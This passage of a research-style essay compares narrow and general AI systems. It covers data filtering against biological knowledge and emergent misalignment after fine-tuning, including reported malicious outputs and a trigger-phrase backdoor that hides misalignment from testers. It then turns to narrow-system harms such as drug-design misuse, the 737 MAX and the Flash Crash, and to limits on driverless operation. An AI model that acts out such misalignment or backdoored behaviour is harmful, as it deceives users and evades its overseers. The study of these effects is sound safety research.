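A less ambitious aim is to keep a general model ignorant of one dangerous subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this by filtering the model's training text. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and the others on a version without documents related to biological threats.

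The filter first searched each document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checks. The stricter version of the filter discarded all the rest, 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version used a second AI model to identify and keep harmless documents, and discarded only 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

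O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous work. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

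The alternative is unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. It can work as well as filtering at first, and it suppressed the knowledge more on the multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't last as well. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind, whereas their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on related text. Even further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly weakened the unlearning method they tested. A company could therefore bring back an unwanted ability by accident while adapting a model for something else.

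This is probably because unlearning mostly hides knowledge, while a model trained on filtered data never acquired it. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the consensus document from the Singapore meeting, describe filtering training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after a model's release.

Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. They stopped models from learning from the medical words and passages in documents, rather than discarding whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered out, the figure was only about 1/30. Both methods had less effect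 on smaller models. The largest model trained with their method scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at other subjects.

However, filters often make mistakes about which material to remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien's second-stage model caught 98% of the relevant documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject can change only the reserved part, which the developers switch off after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to change mainly the reserved part, so a missed document does less harm than it would with a filter.

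Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. The model kept more of its other knowledge than filtered models that knew equally little biology, but training it to a given standard took about 6% more computing power. Restoring the biology took seven times as much further training as it did after a leading unlearning method. The model was tiny by current standards, so the results may not hold for large ones.

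Each of these methods removes one subject from a general model, which leaves the model far from narrow. A filtered model can also use information from outside its training data. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant passage with each question, their filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool could find such passages itself.

Some abilities are probably harder to filter out than knowledge of medicine or biology. Finding flaws in software, the skill that mattered in the cybersecurity incidents, draws on much of the same knowledge as ordinary programming. A developer who filtered out everything related to it might end up with a model that programs poorly.

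### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research organisation, discovered an extreme case by accident in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). None of the examples referred to harming people.

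The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. It wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested that a user who was tired of her husband give him muffins containing antifreeze. On a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were clearly misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways its developers had not intended, and on a larger set the rate was 5.9%. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

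They ran several controls to find the cause, which The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* summarises.

| Fine-tuning examples | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 with insecure code | Strong misalignment |
| Only 500 with insecure code | Little misalignment |
| The same requests with secure code | None |
| The same insecure code, requested for teaching | None |
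| Insecure code only after a trigger phrase | Misalignment only when the trigger appears |

The teaching example is the most informative because the model saw exactly the same code. The difference apparently came from whether the code deceived the user. The trigger result is worrying for testers, who would see a normal model unless they happened to use the trigger phrase.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code also had a different effect from fine-tuning it to obey harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often, but gave more malicious answers to innocent questions.

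Training data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Every set of bad advice had this effect, while good advice on the same subjects did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Slightly wrong advice had a somewhat stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where the model saw no examples of bad answers and received only a score for each answer it gave.

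Other researchers have found the effect in several families of models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

Most of these experiments used artificial data in which every answer was bad, which is more extreme than ordinary specialisation. With answers written by people, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. But good data may not fully protect against it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from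 an online forum. Even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the least popular ones.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 200 harmless examples were enough to eliminate the misalignment, as far as their tests could detect, so a developer who knows about the problem can fix it quickly.

### Why does the change spread?

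A model could fit the insecure-code examples by changing only how it writes code. Soligo and others, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that the general solution, being misaligned everywhere, is much easier to reach and more stable than the narrow one. This may be because "give bad advice" is a simpler rule than "give bad advice about medicine and good advice about everything else".

The narrow solution exists. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that Soligo and colleagues looked for it by adding a KL-divergence loss to the training objective. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, so this loss can penalise a model for changing its behaviour more than necessary. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules for how quickly the weights changed during fine-tuning on one dataset. None produced a model that learned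 the training examples equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to characters that a model learns to imitate from its original training text. On this account, fine-tuning a model on bad advice about cars makes it act like the sort of character who would give such advice. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, to look for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening one that corresponded to toxic characters made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

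Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how similar a model's internal activity on each test question was to its activity on the fine-tuning examples. The more similar the activity, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance (how dissimilar the activity was) and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance grew. They averaged the results over groups of up to 20 questions, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate.

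They also found that rewriting bad advice as computer code, with the same content, roughly halved its effect on other questions. This may be because most of the test questions looked more like requests for advice than like programming tasks. When Li and colleagues instead instructed a model to play an evil character, its harmfulness did not depend on distance, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from instruction.

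The two explanations could both hold if a model learned something like a character that appears mainly in familiar situations. Wang's experiments show that changing one feature can increase or decrease misalignment in GPT-4o, while Li's show that the strength of misalignment in other models varies from question to question. Li's result is more useful to developers because it offers a way to predict which other subjects a narrow dataset will affect.

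Mixing in ordinary data might also keep the change narrow. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was normal conversations, and only one of six models became noticeably misaligned, at a rate of 18%. However, *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* finds that researchers disagree about this remedy partly because of how they test it. Making the test questions longer substantially changes the measured rate of misalignment, so a mixture that seems to work in a standard test may work less well in use.

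### How do specialised systems compare with general ones?

Fine-tuning a general model on one subject doesn't remove the rest of its knowledge. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model on data that was three-quarters about proteins. The model was still general afterward, though its score on a test covering many academic subjects fell from 77.4% to 70.3%.

Fine-tuning does not always produce a better specialist. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a medically fine-tuned model understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart and was more overconfident about it. In *MedMeta* (2026), a medical model was better than a general one at drawing conclusions about a body of research from memory, but the advantage largely disappeared when both had source material to read.

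The results in science are mixed. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tests whether models can reason about images from real experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3% and the four science-specialised ones 25.0%, but the models also differed in size and training, so specialisation may not explain the gap. By contrast, *FrontierMat* (2026), which tests models on materials research, reports that extra training on the subject raised a fairly small general model's score from 36.7% to 55.4%, about level with GPT-6 Astra at 53.7%.

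Systems built for a domain from the start and trained mainly on data from it do much better than general chat models. Liu and colleagues asked four leading chat models to predict the shapes of proteins without using other software, and scored the predictions from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The chat models averaged between 0.15 and 0.22, only slightly better than random shapes, which scored about 0.14. ESMFold, a specialised predictor, averaged between 0.76 and 0.91 on three larger sets of proteins.

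| Task | Specialised systems | General models | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting protein shapes (Liu and colleagues) | 0.76 to 0.91 for ESMFold | 0.15 to 0.22 | Specialised, by a wide margin |
| Materials research (*FrontierMat*) | 55.4% | 53.7% for GPT-6 Astra | About level |
| Reasoning about experiments (*Science Edge Evaluation*) | 25.0% on average | 37.3% on average | General |

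General models are improving at some protein tasks. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) tested whether models given the sequences of 45 proteins could identify the families that parts of each protein belonged to. Claude Fable 5.2 named at least one correct family for 39 of them, compared with 7 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Changing one important amino acid in an enzyme usually changed Fable's prediction of whether the enzyme would work, while a similar change elsewhere did not.

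Mungall and Joachimiak didn't compare these models with specialised tools, but they cite a separate test in which models ranked variants of a protein by how well each would function. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that used only the sequence, but not the leading specialised predictor.

Weather forecasting also still relies on specialised models. *AICON* (2026) describes a global forecasting model that Germany's weather service runs operationally. Its developers used general chatbots only to polish the text of their paper. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) describes another specialised model, which gains detail and accuracy from raw weather observations. Neither paper compares its model with a general chatbot, which would normally look up a forecast rather than calculate one.

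Driving has no comparable test either. Waymo's long record without a human driver shows that a specialised system can drive at scale, but not whether a general model could drive better.

A strong narrow system is easiest to build for a task that has its own kind of data and depends little on knowledge from other subjects. Proteins, weather and driving have large supplies of such data, such as measured structures, atmospheric records and camera footage, and developers can check predictions against outcomes. Programming, research and office work, where companies most want agents, depend more on language and on knowledge from many subjects, which favours general models.

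Even there, a specialised system may not stay separate from a general one. Liu and colleagues connected their language model to a specialised structure predictor, and the combined system can discuss a protein and predict its shape. It was about as accurate as a similar predictor without the language model for proteins of 100 to 299 amino acids, but less accurate for longer ones. General agents can already avoid that loss of accuracy by running a specialised program as a tool.

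## How much harm can a narrow system do within its own domain?

A specialised system that never leaves its domain can still do great harm if the domain is dangerous. Flight-control software, for example, can crash an aircraft.

A narrow system can do harm within its domain mainly through misuse, accidents, bad interactions with other systems, and influence on the people who use it. None of these requires the system to be broadly competent or to resist human control.

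### Misuse: drug design and biology

In 2022 Urbina and colleagues used a drug-design AI model to search for toxic molecules. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design. Some were known chemical weapons, and others were new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers didn't make any of them and published the result as a warning.

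The review stresses how easy it was to redirect the model, since nobody has tested whether the new molecules are as toxic as predicted. Many probably aren't, because the candidates with the highest predicted toxicity are also the ones the model is most likely to have overrated (the optimizer's curse). But an attacker needs only one that works, and the known weapons among the candidates show that the search could find real poisons.

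The model stayed narrow throughout and could only propose molecules. A careful designer can avoid misspecifying an objective by accident, but that doesn't stop a user from deliberately choosing a harmful one.

Biological design tools raise the same problem, and the results could be worse because a virus can spread by itself. These models learn mainly from biological data, such as genetic sequences and protein structures, rather than from text. They can design working proteins that don't exist in nature, and they increasingly predict results that once took trial and error in a laboratory. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

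Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, call biological design tools "narrow but highly capable". Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, argues that they may pose greater risks than chatbots and probably need their own policy. The main worry about chatbots is that they could help beginners, whereas a design tool is likely to be most useful to someone who already has laboratory skills.

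General agents may weaken that distinction. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers agents that can plan scientific work and run specialised software. Such an agent could supply some of the expertise a user lacks. The brief also separates tools that help design or engineer biological material from many that only classify data or check its quality. Two equally narrow tools in the same field can therefore carry very different risks.

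Filtering training data can prevent a chatbot from learning about a dangerous subject, but it is harder to apply to a biology tool, which needs biology data to work. Developers could leave out data on the most dangerous organisms, though that might make the tool less useful to people who develop vaccines against them.

Researchers have done more to assess these risks than to reduce them. RAND, an American research institute, worked with a British think tank to create a Global Risk Index of biological tools, and RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* continues that work. But Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) found in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development* that practical steps to reduce the risk were underdeveloped.

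In August 2026 RAND proposed nine such steps, which Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises. They include protecting biological tools and datasets, and making weapon materials harder to get. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack achieves less against a well-prepared population. Several of these steps would work whether an attacker used a narrow tool, a general agent or no AI. A design on a computer is still a long way from a weapon, since someone has to make and release it.

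### Accident: the Boeing 737 MAX

The software that contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX was far simpler than any modern AI model. It followed fixed rules and learned nothing. Boeing added the software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), so that the MAX would feel the same to pilots as earlier 737s, according to Fortune (2020). The MAX tended to pitch up, and MCAS countered this by pushing the nose down.

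MCAS relied on one sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor failed, and MCAS responded to the false readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after six minutes in March 2019, killing 157. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports a total of 346 deaths.

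A narrow system is easier to test, and testing did reveal this danger. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, and judged the condition "catastrophic". Courthouse News reported that federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. According to CBS News, Boeing noted the result in six internal reports over several years. Boeing did not tell its customers or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and no rule required it to.

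In 2016 one Boeing engineer asked about repeated activations of MCAS, and another employee questioned its use of a single sensor. But Boeing assumed that pilots could overcome a malfunction, although most of them barely knew that MCAS existed, according to Business Jet Traveler. The software was simple enough for its makers to foresee the fault six years before the first crash, but they didn't act on it.

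The FAA later required MCAS to use data from two sensors, according to KSL's *US House report*. Suppose a sensor gives a dangerously false reading once in 100,000 flights. If MCAS relies on one sensor, it will misfire at about that rate. If it acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, it will misfire about once in 10 billion flights. The real improvement is smaller because the same ice or maintenance error can affect both sensors. But when the two disagree, the software can at least leave the flying to the pilots.

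### Interaction: the Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, within minutes. It soon recovered most of the loss and closed 348 points down, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

The two US regulators that investigated the crash traced it to an investor who wanted to protect against a fall in share prices. The investor used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished selling within 20 minutes.

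High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. As prices fell, many firms stopped trading, which left too few buyers. The trouble spread from futures to individual shares, some of which traded at absurd prices.

A simple model shows how the programs could amplify one another. Let $V_t$ be the number of contracts traded in minute $t$ and $B$ the number that would have changed hands anyway. If other programs resell each contract from the selling program $k$ times within the minute, then

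$$V_t = B + 0.09\,(1+k)\,V_{t-1}.$$

Suppose $B$ is 20,000. With no reselling, volume settles at about 22,000 contracts a minute, and the program takes 38 minutes to sell all 75,000. If other programs resell each contract five times, volume settles at about 43,500 and the sale takes 19 minutes. If they resell it 11 times, volume grows by more than 8% every minute.

The rule would have worked well if high volume had meant many willing buyers. But during the crash, much of the volume came from programs passing the same contracts to each other, so the program sold fastest when there were few real buyers.

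The futures price stopped falling after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned during the pause, and the price began to recover when trading resumed.

The cause is still in dispute. The selling program's rule held it to about 9% of trading in the contract, so other sellers must have mattered too. In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing, but it remains unclear how much his orders affected the crash.

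In each of these accounts, the damage came from how traders and programs reacted to one another. Testing each program separately, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend for software modules, would probably not have revealed these reactions. Testing combinations of programs is much harder. About 250 firms traded E-Mini futures during the hour around the crash, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Even if each firm had run only one program, there would have been about 31,000 pairs to test, plus all the larger groups.

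### Influence: systems that rank posts

The ranking part of a recommendation system can only choose the order in which people see posts or videos. Experiments have not directly tested Russell's claim that such systems learn to make people more predictable, but several have measured what happens to people's opinions when the ranking changes.

Many of the results are null. During the 2020 US election, for example, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed what people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

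*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on an imitation of YouTube. In three of them, some participants received recommendations that mostly shared the political slant of the last video they had watched, while others received an even mix. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no substantial effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, so the experiments can't rule out effects that build up over months.

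Other researchers have found small effects by changing which posts people see on X. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds for a week. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effects could be close to zero or about twice as large.

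A longer experiment produced a similar result. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. On average, the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. The extension that re-ranked the feeds worked only on desktop computers, so it missed most of what people see on their phones.

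Stray and colleagues also found that the new rankings slightly reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X by about 20 seconds a day. A less divisive feed therefore doesn't always reduce use, and a platform that ranks posts to hold people's attention may not be holding it as well as it could.

These two experiments tested rankings that researchers had designed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's own ranking in 2023, with 4,965 users over about seven weeks. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the ranked one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to favour Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. The ranking had no significant effect on their well-being, party loyalty or hostility between parties.

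Switching the ranking off did not have the opposite effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing afterwards. That could also explain why the Meta study found no effect, since it only switched the ranking off. But the 24% of users who started with the time-ordered feed had chosen it, and they may simply respond to ranking differently from the others.

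The evidence suggests that ranking can change some opinions slightly, but not that it has radicalised whole populations. Small effects can still matter because a platform can change its ranking for everyone at once. In a country with 100 million users, a shift of one percentage point would mean a million people had changed their minds.

### Mathematics with effects outside mathematics

A system that only does mathematics could do more harm than one that only plays chess, because people use mathematics to protect bank accounts, medical records and military secrets. Its objective can still be almost as exact as the chess system's, since a computer can check a formal proof much as it can check whether a chess move is legal.

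Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that each company, while testing models it had not yet released, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods, so they existed before the models did. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which are designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

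The models were general, and the companies did not discuss whether a system trained only on mathematics could have made the same discoveries. If such a system made them, a correct proof would be just as useful to an attacker. Checking that the proof was correct would not establish that it was safe to publish.

Earlier findings had less practical effect. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a new digital signature scheme and a weakened version of a widely used cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. The December findings have not caused encryption to collapse either, as a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical. Two days before the announcement, Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts had seen no evidence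 that AI had cracked modern encryption.

Even a future attack can threaten data that people encrypt today. The US National Security Agency warned on 2 December that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later (NSA (2026) called for an immediate move to the new standards). Suppose that an organisation must keep its data secret for $x$ years, will take $y$ years to replace its encryption, and faces attackers who will be able to break the old encryption in $z$ years. Some of its data is at risk if

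$$x + y > z.$$

A hospital that must protect records for 30 years and needs two years to change its encryption is safe only if the old encryption lasts at least 32 years. Changing it sooner protects new records, but not copies that attackers have already made.

The companies have limited the danger by withholding their methods and telling the government first. Both also plan to replace their own vulnerable encryption by mid-2027. Finding a weakness early can help defenders if they get enough time to act on it.

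### Does the harm stop when someone switches the system off?

One reply to these cases is that people can simply stop using a harmful narrow system. Such a system is unlikely to resist, because it usually has no model of its off switch. How much this helps depends on how quickly people act and on whether the harm continues without the system. As a rough formula,

$$H = hT + R,$$

where $H$ is the total harm, $h$ is the average harm per day while the system is running, and $T$ is the number of days before someone stops it. $R$ is the harm that still occurs afterwards. Switching the system off sooner reduces $T$, but may do nothing about $R$.

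| Case | What stopping the system achieves | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX software | Prevents further crashes | Nothing, though the deaths are permanent |
| Trading programs | Gives buyers time to return | Some financial losses |
| X's ranking | Ends its direct effect on the feed | Changed opinions and the accounts people follow |
| Drug-design model | Prevents new designs | Use of any saved designs |
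| Biological design tool | Prevents new designs | Spread of any pathogen already released |
| Model that finds cryptographic weaknesses | Prevents new discoveries by that model | Use of any knowledge that has spread |

The reply works best for accidents and trading. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after its second crash, and Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* notes that it was still out of service 18 months later. But they had not grounded it after the first crash, and 157 more people died in the second. In the Flash Crash, the exchange's automatic pause worked within seconds. A person would have struggled even to understand what was happening, so a fast system needs an off switch that is also fast.

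If an AI tool helped design a pathogen, switching the tool off after the first infection wouldn't stop the pathogen from spreading. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. And if the developer had released the tool's weights, nobody could switch off every copy.

It also fails for knowledge, though people can sometimes limit the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI can restrict access to their findings, but they found weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. Organisations can replace vulnerable encryption but not people's immune systems, and vaccines take time to develop and distribute.

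### Which catastrophic risks remain?

Narrowness reduces the risk of people losing control of an AI system more than it reduces other risks. A flight-control program can't persuade an engineer to leave it running, copy itself to another computer or gather resources for a later plan. Narrowness also makes accidents easier to anticipate, as Boeing's early tests of MCAS showed.

Narrowness gives much less protection against misuse, because a skilled attacker can supply the harmful goal, the laboratory and the ability to act that a biological design tool lacks. It also doesn't prevent harmful interactions between systems, and replacing one general system with many narrow ones could even create more of these interactions. Whether such a collection would itself amount to a general system is a separate question.

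Of these cases, biological tools pose the clearest risk of a catastrophe that could kill millions. The cryptographic weaknesses could also have severe effects if attackers exploited them before organisations changed their encryption. The harm from the 737 MAX crashes could not have spread beyond the aircraft and the places where they came down. A tool that can only design viruses is therefore not made much safer by that limit, and its developer would do better to control who can use it.

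## Do deployed systems stay within the domain they were approved for?

A system's narrow domain protects people only while it stays narrow. After deployment, the domain can grow in four ways. Users can use the system outside its limits, its maker can widen those limits, someone can connect it to new tools or machines, or an organisation can replace a narrow model with a general one while offering the same service.

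The best evidence comes from driving, because regulators specify where each driverless system may operate and collect crash reports. Medicine has the most detailed rules for changing an AI system after approval. There is less evidence from policing and robotics, but general models are starting to take over work in those fields that once needed purpose-built machines.

### Operating conditions in driving

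*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering body SAE International and better known as J3016, provides the usual vocabulary. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A Level 2 system steers, brakes and accelerates while a person watches the road. A Level 4 system needs no human help within its operating conditions, according to guidance from the industry group AVSC. A Level 5 system would not be limited to particular conditions.

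The standard uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a feature's makers designed it to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes the conditions it has approved for each company. In November 2026, its entry for WeRide AI covered daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, at up to 50 miles per hour and in nothing worse than light rain or similar weather.

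A J3016 level describes how the designers meant to divide the work between driver and system, which may not be what happens on the road. Under the standard, a person who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. That helps settle who is responsible, but it doesn't ensure that the driver pays attention.

Safety depends more on whether anything enforces the conditions. No company may deploy a driverless car on California's public roads until the California DMV has approved its application. The version of the rules that the California DMV (2025) proposed also requires the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside the domain it has disclosed. Driver-assistance systems have often relied on instructions in the owner's manual instead.

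### When drivers go beyond the limits

Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Drivers could switch it on in places where Tesla had not designed it to work. According to Day on Torts' *Investigation into Self-Driving Car Crash in Florida*, a law firm's summary, US investigators of a 2019 crash criticised Tesla for allowing this. They also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the vehicle safety regulator, for not making carmakers prevent it.

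NHTSA later examined 956 reported crashes in which Autopilot might have been on. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the remaining 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something ahead that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | The driver wasn't supervising |
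| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 | The driver used Autopilot outside the conditions Tesla recommended |
| The car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering | 111 | The driver probably didn't realise that the steering was off |

At least 13 of these crashes were fatal, and NHTSA concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently contributed to them. Most of the 467 crashes involved poor supervision or confusion rather than use on the wrong kind of road. But Tesla had designed Autopilot to work only with an attentive driver, so using it without constant supervision was also outside its limits.

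NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 of the crashes into something ahead for which investigators could determine how long the hazard had been visible. It had been in view for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with a record of the driver's response, the driver braked in the last second or not at all. These drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's checks on their attention, so drivers could pass the checks without paying enough attention.

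Autopilot's design contributed to the problem, along with careless drivers. NHTSA compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers and called Tesla an "industry outlier". The other systems let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed automatically. Autopilot resisted these adjustments and switched off its steering if the driver persisted, which discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. NHTSA thought the name "Autopilot" also encouraged too much trust.

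NHTSA's investigation doesn't show how much more often Teslas crashed than competitors' cars. Tesla receives crash data directly from its cars, while most of its competitors rely on customers to report crashes and so may learn of fewer. NHTSA accounted for this by looking at how the crashes happened as well as counting them.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million US cars with Autopilot and changed their software. Drivers could still use the automatic steering outside controlled-access highways after the update. According to the recall notice, which Teslarati quotes, the update added checks for drivers who did so and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

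Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in updated cars, none with a reported injury. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the update, so the number alone doesn't show that it failed. But owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that when NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Tesla had updated 98.8% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that isn't evidence that drivers now stay within the software's limits.

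In medicine, using a device outside its approved limits is often legal. A device's intended use is the purpose its maker claims for it, such as detecting bleeding in brain scans of adults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the evidence for that purpose, but US law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other purposes, which is called off-label use. For example, a doctor could use the brain-scan tool on a child even if its maker had tested it only on adults. Intended use therefore restricts doctors much less than it restricts the companies that sell the devices.

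### When the maker widens the limits

A passenger can't make a Waymo taxi drive outside its service area, but Waymo can ask regulators for a larger one. In November 2025, California extended the company's permit to the whole San Francisco Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The permit had previously covered only the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and an area mostly within the Los Angeles city limits.

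In August 2026, a second California regulator approved a larger Waymo ride service (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles*, 2026). Waymo's public service reached 14 US cities in September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In October, the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five markets, which Lambert compared with Tesla's entire robotaxi area in Houston (*Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

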